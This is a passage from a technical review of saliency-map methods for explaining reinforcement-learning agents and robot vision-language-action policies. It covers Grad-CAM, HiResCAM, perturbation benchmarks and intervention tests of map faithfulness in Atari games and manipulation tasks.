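VisionMask keeps the agent's weights fixed during training and passes gradients back through the agent to train the network that produces the masks. It does not use the gradients themselves as saliency scores. The training objective has several parts. The agent should still choose the same action when it sees the screen through that action's mask. The chosen action's logit should be higher through its own mask than through the masks for other actions. When the mask is inverted, so that only the supposedly irrelevant pixels remain, the agent should have no preference among the actions. The objective also penalizes the area of the masks, because otherwise a mask that shows the entire screen would do very well.

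Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on four two-dimensional video games, a three-dimensional shooter (VizDoom) and a driving simulator. Their main measure was how often the agent chose the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. VisionMask scored highest in all six environments, with 95.9 percent on Super Mario Bros, 87.8 percent on VizDoom and at least 98 percent on the rest. SARFA scored only 16.9 percent on Super Mario Bros but 97.6 percent on the driving simulator. VisionMask also had the best insertion score in every environment and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros.

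The accuracy gap is very large, but the comparison favors VisionMask, which is trained to make the agent choose the same action from the masked input, and the accuracy score measures almost exactly that. SARFA's scores measure how much each region matters when it alone is blurred, and they weren't designed to be used as masks. Explainer is a fairer comparison because it also learns masks, although it was built for image classifiers. It reached 92.2 percent on Super Mario Bros and 97.6 percent on Ms. Pac-Man, where VisionMask reached 98.7 percent. The insertion scores depend less directly on the training objective, and on them VisionMask's lead over Explainer is small in some places: 18.1 against 17.6 on VizDoom, and 25.8 against 24.4 on the driving simulator, where SARFA scored 25.6. The results don't include a random ordering of pixels for comparison.

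The reference image also affects the scores. On Super Mario Bros, replacing the background with plain black worsened the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved the deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8.

The best evidence for individual masks comes from removing what they highlight and checking whether the agent acts differently. In one scene Mario moves left, and VisionMask highlights a piranha plant. When Zuo and colleagues removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead. In another, removing the car ahead in Enduro made the agent accelerate. These examples were selected, but the agent's action could have stayed the same, which would have counted against the masks. The user study was a weaker test because a negative result was unlikely. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine actions with VisionMask's maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent, and over 89 percent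 said yes. Participants didn't see maps from any other method or have to predict what the agent would do next.

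## Computing maps through frame stacks, memory and robot actions

After choosing a target, one still has to compute its gradient with respect to the screen pixels, and an agent's network complicates this step. One frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so Atari agents usually take the last four frames as input, stacked like the colour channels of a photograph. *Memory Lens* (2016) treats such a stack as a memory of fixed capacity, in contrast to recurrent networks, whose memory adapts to the task.

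### Frame stacks and flattened layers

The gradient has the same shape as the input, so a stack of four frames gives four maps, one per frame. It's best to keep these maps separate. Suppose a unit detects motion by subtracting the previous frame from the current one. Its gradient is +1 for a pixel in the current frame and −1 for the same pixel in the previous frame. Summing the maps without first taking absolute values therefore gives zero at the pixels the unit uses to detect motion.

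Grad-CAM gives only one map for the whole stack. The first convolutional layer sums its filters' responses to all four frames, so every feature map from that layer on mixes the frames, and no later step can separate them.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which suits many image classifiers better than Atari agents. These classifiers average each feature map into a single number, then compute the class scores from these averages with one fully connected layer. The gradient of a score is therefore the same in every cell of a feature map, and averaging it loses nothing. Atari agents usually flatten the maps into one long list and give each cell its own weight, because the right move can depend on where the ball is. The gradient can then differ between cells, and averaging it discards those differences.

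Suppose a feature map responds to the ball and has two cells, left and right, with activations $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the logit for "move left" is $A_1 - A_2$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, +1 and −1, to get 0, so its map is blank wherever the ball is, even though the ball's position alone determines the logit. If the logit is $3A_1 - A_2$ instead, the average is 1, and Grad-CAM marks a ball on the right as evidence for moving left, even though a ball there lowers the logit.

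Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid the averaging. Their method multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

With the ball on the right, the activations are (0, 1) and HiResCAM gives (0, −1), which is what each cell contributes to the logit. The same holds for any network that ends in one fully connected layer. Its score is $S_c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b$ and the gradients are the weights $w^k_{ij}$, so each cell of the map is exactly what that cell adds to the score. However, this guarantee applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, each of which depends on a fairly large patch of the screen.

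In Draelos and Carin's experiments on photographs, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's maps for "person" more focused on the person 65 percent of the time, and HiResCAM's 22 percent, even though Grad-CAM is the less faithful method. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a measure of faithfulness, because the network may not rely on the object at all. Their own measure of error isn't independent, because it treats the HiResCAM map as the truth, so HiResCAM's error is always zero. Their case for HiResCAM's faithfulness therefore rests mainly on the algebra.

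HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover most agents. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that it doesn't hold when several fully connected layers follow the convolutions, and the usual Atari network has a hidden layer between the flattened feature maps and the Q-values. HiResCAM then amounts to gradient times input at a late layer, and it can fail where the gradient is flat. It still keeps opposite gradients from cancelling, so it's the safer choice for agents that flatten their feature maps.

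Early work on agents used ordinary Grad-CAM. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) applied it to an actor-critic agent, normally at the last convolutional layer, and used the chosen action's score before the softmax as the target. They replaced the final ReLU with an ELU, which compresses negative values into the range from −1 to 0 instead of setting them to zero. In the space shooter BeamRider, the maps highlighted the remaining torpedoes in the corner of the screen even when the agent chose an action that didn't fire one. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent ran out of oxygen because it had never learned to surface, and the oxygen bar was dark in the map. The researchers suggested that the agent might never have connected the empty bar with the end of the game.

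### Six saliency methods on Breakout and Seaquest

A dark oxygen bar in a saliency map is weak evidence that an agent ignores its oxygen level. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that Grad-CAM also left the bar dark for their Seaquest agents, including one that surfaced when its oxygen ran low. Guided backpropagation showed strong gradients around the bar for that same agent.

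Rosynski and colleagues compared six methods across two games and four agents. The agents were a dueling DQN with four stacked frames, an actor-critic agent with three, and a recurrent version of each. The methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and two new variants of Grad-CAM that discard negative gradients during the backward pass. Rosynski and colleagues called a method "stable" if its highlights appeared on most frames of a video.

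They judged guided backpropagation the most stable method for every agent and both games, and the plain gradient too noisy to be very useful. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, although it was designed for the last one. In deeper layers, its highlights were often slightly misplaced or inverted, so that everything lit up except the objects. Averaging over a flattened layer may be part of the cause, because it can give a feature map the wrong sign at the object's location. On the first layer in Breakout, the merged map usefully showed the ball's last few positions as a trail. Guided backpropagation gave positive gradients at the ball's old position and negative ones around its current position, so adding up those maps would have erased the trail.

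Maps of a whole game also need a common scale. Dividing each frame's map by its own maximum always makes the strongest pixel fully bright, even when its gradient is a hundredth of what it was a second earlier. Rosynski and colleagues found that maps scaled this way flashed. Scaling over the entire video gave smoother transitions and left the highlights faint in states the agent had rarely visited. They preferred this second method for comparing the value and advantage streams.

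The gradients for one actor were so small that they had to be multiplied by 250 to be visible. This can happen when the gradient is taken of an action's probability, after the softmax. If an agent gives an action a probability of 0.99, the derivative of that probability with respect to the action's logit is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and it shrinks further as the agent becomes more certain. Taking the gradient of the logit itself, as Weitkamp and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

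The maps were most useful for finding bugs. While Rosynski and colleagues were building a recurrent Seaquest agent, one version scored more than 3,000 points and seemed to work. Its advantage stream gave orderly maps, but the gradients in its value stream were strong and chaotic. The researchers checked the value stream and found two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two streams merged. The finished agent scored 9,521. In another agent, the maps showed that frames were stacked incorrectly. These findings hold whether or not the maps are faithful, because the errors were in the code.

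The verdicts on the methods are much less secure, because they all rest on visual inspection. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation works like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this because the method highlighted whole objects and the contrast grew as agents improved. But an edge detector would also outline every fish in Seaquest, and they themselves explain the alternating positive and negative rings around objects by comparing them to the Laplace operator, a classical edge filter. They didn't run a randomization test, which would have addressed the dispute directly.

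Their claim about early training also lacks a comparison with an untrained network. One of their Grad-CAM variants highlighted fish and the submarine after 325 episodes, whereas learning became visible in the rewards only after about 1,500. Without maps from an untrained network, nobody can tell how much of the early highlighting came from learning. They also expected Grad-CAM to pick out the particular fish that the agent was chasing or fleeing, but found no sign of it. This negative result is easier to believe because it went against their hopes.

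### Gradients through recurrent memory

A recurrent agent combines the current frame $x_t$ with a memory vector $h_{t-1}$ to produce a new memory vector $h_t$, and chooses its action from that. An old frame can affect the present Q-value only through all the memory vectors in between, and the chain rule multiplies one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial Q_n}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial Q_n}{\partial h_n}\, \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

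Over 50 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10 percent per step falls to about 0.5 percent of its original size, while one that grows by 10 percent per step becomes about 117 times as large. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) found the shrinking in practice. On recordings of brain activity, saliency maps of standard recurrent networks picked out important regions only in the last few time steps. The paper proposes a new recurrent cell that draws directly on earlier inputs, which gives the gradient a shortcut. This helps when designing a network, but not when explaining one that is already built.

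The faint gradients are correct, because a tiny change to an early frame would hardly move the Q-value. The problem is again saturation. Suppose the agent saw a locked door 200 steps ago and its memory holds that fact firmly. Darkening the door's pixels slightly would change almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, but an open door in that frame would have changed the agent's whole route.

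Influence can also spread so thinly that the map becomes unreadable. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) differentiates the last Q-value of an episode with respect to every earlier observation, then computes each observation's share of the total:

$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\lVert \partial Q_n / \partial x_t \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert \partial Q_n / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

Recall Density is this share averaged over many episodes, which avoids relying on one striking episode as an illustration. For every memory model and task, the influence was spread across the entire episode. Because the shares always add up to one, Recall Density doesn't measure how large the total influence was.

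Greydanus and colleagues reduced an agent's memory vector by 1 percent and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. They called the result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Their method also shows only when the memory matters, not which earlier frame the information came from.

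Another option is to backpropagate through only the current step. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) does this for a planner that predicts a series of actions from one initial image. The method holds the recurrent state and the selected action fixed and measures how sensitive that action's logit is to the image at the current step. The resulting map is readable, but it explains only the current decision, given the memory. It assigns no saliency to an object that influenced the plan three steps earlier and now acts only through the memory.

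### Robot policies that output sequences of actions

An Atari agent chooses from at most 18 actions, whereas a robot arm is controlled by numbers for how far to move along each axis, how much to turn and how far to open the gripper. Vision-language-action (VLA) models compute these numbers from camera images, a written instruction and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. Many VLA models output a chunk of several future actions, so there is no obvious choice of which number to take the gradient of.

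Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, reduce the chunk to a single number. They average its $K$ actions into one vector $u$ and project that vector onto its own direction:

$$u = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad s = u^{\top}\, \text{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

Differentiation treats the quantity inside $\text{sg}$, for stop-gradient, as a constant. The full formula has a small extra term to prevent division by zero. If the average movement is $u = (3, 4)$, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 5. The gradient then measures how much changing each pixel would lengthen or shorten the movement along that direction.

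Pixels that would only turn the movement get a gradient of zero. If brightening a pixel pushes the action towards (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the current direction (0.6, 0.8), its gradient is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This would happen even if the direction weren't held fixed, because the length of $u$ has the same gradient. So the map shows what makes the robot move farther in its current direction, which isn't always what people want to know. To find out why the arm went to the left cup instead of the right one, it would make more sense to project onto the difference between the two movements, much as one can subtract two Q-values. Averaging can also hide movement, since a chunk that reaches out and pulls back can average to almost nothing.

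Zhao and colleagues used the map to check STAR, their method for improving robot policies. They had noticed that covering up the target object changed a VLA model's internal state less in its late layers than in its middle ones. STAR carries some of the processing from earlier layers into the last third of the network without retraining. They tested it on π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, in LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with altered instructions, objects and scenes. With STAR, a larger share of the gradient fell on the target object in all five parts of the benchmark.

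A masking experiment supports the gradient result. Zhao and colleagues replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and measured the relative change in a late layer, which was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it. As controls, they masked the same number of scattered pixels and a background rectangle of similar area. Masking the object changed the layer 1.8 times as much as the stronger control without STAR, and 2.0 times as much with it. Attention maps, which show how heavily a transformer network draws on each part of its input, barely changed, so someone who relied on them would have missed the effect.

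However, a larger share of gradient on the right object doesn't reliably mean better performance. On average, π0.5 succeeded in 50.1 percent of attempts with STAR and 48.2 percent without it. Nearly all of the gain came from the part with changed tasks, where success rose from 6.8 to 18.8 percent. Success fell slightly in three of the other four parts, even though the gradient share also rose there.

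Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, avoid choosing a direction by using the error as the target. They blur a small region of the image, or mask an entire camera view, and record how much worse the policy predicts the action in a human demonstration:

$$r(S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(I \text{ with region } S \text{ altered}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(I)$$

A region gets a high score if removing it pushes the prediction away from the demonstrated action in any direction. This score requires a demonstration, and it explains how the policy gets the action right, which isn't quite the same as explaining what the policy does.

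Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to predict these scores, then trained π0.5 to direct its attention accordingly. On four real tasks that require precision, such as inserting a straw and plugging in a connector, average success rose from 77.0 to 91.5 percent. The share of attention that matched hand-drawn boxes around the relevant regions rose from 16.3 to 35.7 percent. Agreement with the boxes measures how plausible the attention looks to people, but the gain in success suggests that the scores contain useful information about the task.

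### Measuring the effect on task success

A change in the next action can be a poor guide to whether the robot will finish its task. If a blurred camera image sends the arm two centimetres off course while it is still far from the cup, the arm can correct the error with the next image, but when the gripper is about to close, a deviation of a few millimetres can ruin the grasp. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, whether the robot finishes is a question about outcomes instead of behaviour, and answering it means running the robot to the end of the task.

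In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for whole types of input. They blocked the connections through which the action-generating part of the network draws on the image or the text, and counted successes over 200 attempts on each set of simulated tasks. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.5 percent to 39.0 percent without the text and to zero without the image. On three other sets, blocking the text made almost no difference. OpenVLA, an open-source model, failed every time without the text, but the blocked text included the fixed wording of its prompt, so this doesn't prove that the model follows instructions.

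Such numbers are hard to interpret. When Shi and colleagues kept image and text from interacting at the earlier stage, where π0.5 processes its inputs, success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero. When they also blocked the text during action generation, success rose back to 71.5 percent. Since removing more information shouldn't help, the drop to zero probably came partly from internal states unlike anything in training. The 71.5 percent suggests that the model can often infer the task from the scene alone. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also found that the instruction contributed relatively little to π0.5's actions, although the object named in the instruction could still be decoded from the model's internal states.

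In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) also ask *when* an input matters. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on 30 simulated tasks. They divided one successful run of each task into three to six phases, splitting it where the robot's movements changed abruptly. They then paired each phase with each of four inputs (an outside camera, a wrist camera, proprioception and language) to form blocks, such as "wrist camera during the second phase".

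To test a set of blocks, Kim and Park reran the task from the same starting state. They supplied the real inputs for the blocks in the set and neutral replacements for the rest: an average image, an average position or an empty instruction. The real inputs came from wherever the robot now was, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed. The value of a set $S$ was the probability of success,

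$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau^S)\big]$$

where $\tau^S$ is the resulting run and $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. They then estimated each block's Shapley value from 128 randomly sampled orders per task, which comes to 2,688 runs for 20 blocks.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most at the beginning and proprioception later. In another, language was prominent early, and the wrist camera and proprioception became prominent later. A single score per input for the whole run would have hidden these changes.

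Kim and Park checked the rankings by rerunning the whole task in versions of the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion measures how much success drops when the top one to five blocks are replaced, and insertion measures how much success returns when only those blocks are real. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases (IMPACT-VLA) | 0.810 | 0.104 |
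| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA clearly beat the ranking by change in the next action on both tests, which is good evidence that the immediate action is the wrong thing to measure if the question is about success. Its lead over the rankings by success that take less compute is not as impressive, because the difference from Shapley values within each phase wasn't statistically clear, and on deletion neither was the difference from replacing one block at a time. The insertion scores are low for every method because a robot with only five real blocks seldom finishes a task.

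Using grey images, blurred images or noise as the replacement instead of the average image changed the scores but preserved most of the ranking. Rank correlations between versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and the three most important blocks were largely the same.

Kim and Park also report that some later inputs contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when an earlier input was missing, with the average gain rising from 0.025 to 0.082. But they calculated this for pairs of blocks they had selected because the two contributed less together than separately, which guaranteed a rise. Better evidence comes from a smaller set of pairs that they retested in fresh runs. The effect persisted on average in those runs but was less consistent from pair to pair.

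All these results come from one policy in one simulator, and a single successful run defines each task's phases. The blocks are also coarse. They can show that the wrist camera was essential while the gripper closed, but not which part of its image the robot needed.

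## Testing what a map says about an agent

People mostly look at saliency maps of agents to find out what an agent is trying to do. A map can't establish this, because it only measures how sensitive one output is to one screen. If the gap in the wall of bricks lights up in Breakout, that isn't enough to establish that the agent has learned to aim the ball at gaps, because that claim also covers how the agent would act in other situations.

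Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers had backed up such conclusions by other means. In 11 of the 90 papers they started from, they found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran a further experiment for only 3 of the claims.

Those three experiments were simple. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. The same researchers turned a triangle of enemy ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Others doubted that a Seaquest agent understood its oxygen gauge, so they ran more games and found that it usually died of suffocation.

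Some of the other claims can't be tested as they stand. One is that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that nobody could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. One could instead test the claim that the agent shoots at divers as readily as at enemies.

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Write the claim so that an experiment could contradict it. Atrey and colleagues suggest a template: the objects *X* are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise *R*, and this leads it to do *B*. In Breakout, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise an unfinished tunnel, and this leads it to steer the ball there.
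2. Change the game's internal state, for example by moving the tunnel, and let the game draw the new screen.
3. Measure what the agent does as well as what the map shows. If the agent aims at the moved tunnel but the bright patch doesn't follow, the map has missed something. If neither follows, the map may be accurate and the claim wrong.
4. Repeat the comparison with maps from other methods, since a pattern that only one method produces may come from that method.

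### Changing the game instead of the pixels

The second step matters because a game draws its screen from an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks and the current score. Blurring the ball or painting over a ghost changes the screen but not the state, so the result is often a picture that the game could never draw. If the edit touches only the latest of four stacked frames, the ball vanishes between one frame and the next. Such a picture is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the network's training. As with a grey square on a photograph, the agent may be reacting to the edit itself rather than to the missing ball.

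Atrey and colleagues call edits that change only pixels *distortions*. They prefer edits that change the state but preserve the concept the claim is about. Mirroring the board, for example, preserves a tunnel. An edit to the state can change too much, as when teleporting the player to another part of the board changes its distance to every enemy at once. To edit the state, they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set every variable. They trained agents for two games with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and computed plain gradient maps, the blurring maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and the object maps of Iyer and colleagues.

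They first tested the tunnel claim in Breakout. If the agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should move with the tunnel. They mirrored the wall of bricks, then the wall, ball and paddle together, but the bright patch did not reappear around the new tunnel in either case. They also shifted the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right, so its saliency depended on its location as well as on its being a tunnel.

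This result refutes the general claim that the agent has learned about tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't show that the original map was unfaithful. An agent that always digs in the same corner may have learned only about that corner, in which case a faithful map should stop highlighting the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Distinguishing this from an unfaithful map would require knowing whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel, and the Breakout experiment measured only saliency.

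The second experiment did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. That suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200, equally often;
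- they froze it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, all four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The saliency of the score display hardly reacted and followed nearly the same course as in normal play. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four manipulations. Even the highest figure means that one accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in the other. The blurring maps did worse, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.02. (The paper's text calls all but one of the object-map correlations statistically insignificant, but in its table three of the four are significant. They are weak either way.)

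The maps were partly right, because they marked the score as influential and tampering with the score did change the agent's performance. But they didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would do harm. Someone who had only the maps would have expected all four manipulations to be about equally harmless. The comparison is also a hard test for the maps, because they measure the effect on the agent's next decision, while reward depends on hundreds of decisions.

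The third claim came from watching Amidar, where enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. In the object maps, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues changed the distances themselves, the correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.04. The blurring maps gave the claim slightly more support. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. But under intervention these correlations also shrank and lost their consistent sign, so nearness probably wasn't the cause of the higher saliency.

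The evidence comes from two games and one type of agent. An edited state can also be unfamiliar to the agent even if the game can draw it; for example, no normal game of Amidar starts at 3,000 points and counts down. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated edits don't suit agents with a recurrent memory, since the agent remembers the earlier edits. Still, their results support their conclusion that saliency maps are a source of hypotheses and not of explanations. Since then, researchers who use a map as an explanation have had to provide evidence for it.

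A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows for certain which inputs caused a trained network's output, so there is no right answer to compare a map with. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) aims to provide a system where the right answer is known. It reimplements the Atari console chip by chip so that gradients can pass through it from the joystick to the screen. Its memory and screen matched an established emulator exactly on all 64 games tested. The console's logic is discrete and has no true gradient, so the system uses substitute gradients, but anyone can compare an attribution with what the machine does. This tests attribution methods on a complex system, but it doesn't explain why a trained agent moves the joystick.

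### Randomization and insertion tests on Atari agents

Researchers can also test the maps themselves before drawing conclusions from them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the randomization and insertion tests from image classification to DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game. It compared five perturbation methods. Three were plain occlusion, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA. The fourth, RISE, covers the screen with many random masks and averages them, weighting each by the resulting Q-value. The fifth, LIME, divides the screen into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.

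In the randomization test, most of the maps changed as they should. The main exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues tried covering regions with black instead of blurring them, which made little difference. They also tried scoring only the chosen action instead of summing the changes over all actions, which made the maps depend far more on the output layer. This result was the first computational evidence for the criticism that Puri and colleagues had made with their chess example.

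(LIME also failed on one measure of similarity, which compares edges. Its maps for a given screen all share the same segments and therefore the same edges, so this failure probably says more about the measure.)

The insertion test started from a completely hidden screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the screen, in order of saliency. Huber and colleagues hid the pixels with either black or random values, and they tracked either the Q-value or the advantage of the chosen action. The table gives the average areas under the curve for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better. The last column gives the results for uncovering pixels in random order.

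| Output tracked, and what hides the pixels | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, random values | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random values | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

When the test uses black, occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA is best for the advantage. This fits what each measures, since SARFA ignores features that raise or lower every action's value together. Huber and colleagues found that all the other methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did.

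When the test used random values, occlusion and SARFA, which had scored best, both did worse than a random order of pixels. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random order beat every method when the test tracked the advantage. The methods did poorly even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that did well on this test.

This happened because both methods had made their maps by covering parts of the input with black. When Huber and colleagues used a noisy perturbation for SARFA instead, its advantage score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in the test with random values, but its score in the test with black fell to about the level of a random order. So a good insertion score partly reflects using the same kind of perturbation to make the map and to test it.

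There is another reason to doubt the SARFA results. The appendix's formula for SARFA uses the divergence between the other actions where Puri and colleagues use a similarity. If the code did the same, it raised the scores of features that affect the other actions, which SARFA is meant to penalise.

### Following saliency per object through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) replied more directly to Atrey and colleagues in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revised in 2026. They agree that looking at a few frames from one trained agent makes it easy to invent explanations. Instead of using heatmaps, they measure how much saliency falls on each object, averaged over many frames, and how that changes as the agent learns.

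Their main method is LRP, in two stages. The first passes the output's relevance back to the last hidden layer and keeps the set $S$ of units that together hold 90 percent of it. The second passes each of those units back to the pixels. The score of an object $o$ over a set of frames $X$ is then

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ for the output and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ for that unit. Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 labelled frames throughout training. This deals neatly with the suspicion that a method merely traces edges: the edges in the frames stay the same, so any change in the scores must come from the agent's weights.

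In Breakout, they compared ten agents for each of four learning algorithms: the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO, and DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of future rewards as well as their average. At first, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle in all four kinds of agent, before their results improved. By the end, DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for A2C and PPO agents.

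That leads to a prediction that could have failed: changing how the bricks look should hurt the first pair more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

which is −1 when the agent loses everything and 0 when nothing changes. For DQN and QR-DQN it approached −1, and for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, about as many pixels in all, and no agent suffered.

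The replay buffer is a plausible cause of the saliency on the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents. It stores past moments that the agents learn from many times, so rare brick patterns can have an outsized influence. When Beylier and colleagues trained DQN agents with buffers of different sizes, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25 percent with small buffers to about 60 percent with large ones, and the agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The experiment used only three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. But it is better evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because only the buffer size changed.

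A fifth of the saliency for A2C and PPO still fell on the bricks, although recolouring the bricks didn't affect either agent. A 20 percent share therefore doesn't mean that an agent depends on an object's appearance to that extent, or at all. The shares are useful for comparing agents on the same frames, but they are a poor measure of how much a single agent relies on an object.

The second study used a custom Pong game with two balls. In one version, only the first ball brought points. In another, the agent was also rewarded for each hit on the second ball and penalised for each miss. The maps showed more saliency on the first ball for agents trained on the first version, and more on the second ball for agents trained on the other. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with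 more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change the pattern. For agents from the first version, the maps also showed some saliency on the worthless second ball, and these agents sometimes went after it, which the score alone wouldn't have revealed.

The third study is weaker. A simulated arm, driven by 26 muscles, had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a display indicated. Agents relied more on proprioception than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agents could memorise their positions. Beylier and colleagues trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, and the buttons received more saliency in these agents ($p = 0.009$). But the new agents had hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the others, and the difference in saliency was no longer statistically clear when the researchers used plain gradients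 instead of LRP. The study also did not test memorisation directly, by moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and seeing whether they missed.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, and the main contrasts in Breakout and Pong remained. The absolute shares of saliency varied, and SmoothGrad put noticeably more on the bricks for A2C and PPO. In Pong, all three methods put over 60 percent of the saliency on the background. LRP focused more on objects, which Beylier and colleagues took as a reason to prefer it. That reason rests on plausibility, since nobody has shown that the agents ignore the background. They also found that doubling the size of the ball in Pong increased its saliency even before training, so size affects saliency independently of what the agent has learned.

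To use the method, someone must decide what the objects are and label them in every frame. For Atari, Beylier and colleagues read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory, and in the arm simulation the software supplied the labels. Camera images from a real robot have no such source of labels. All the objects must also be visible in every frame, without overlapping. The method covers only objects, not relations such as the distance between an enemy and the player, so it couldn't have expressed the third claim that Atrey and colleagues tested.

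Beylier and colleagues answer the complaint that people interpret saliency maps without testing them, and they show that differences in saliency can point to the agents that will fail when a particular object changes. They don't overturn the finding that saliency is a poor guide to how an agent uses what it sees. In both the Breakout and the Pong study, the researchers used saliency scores only to choose which behavioural test to run, and relied on the test to settle the question. This is the exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues had in mind, though Beylier and colleagues have made saliency a much better tool for it.

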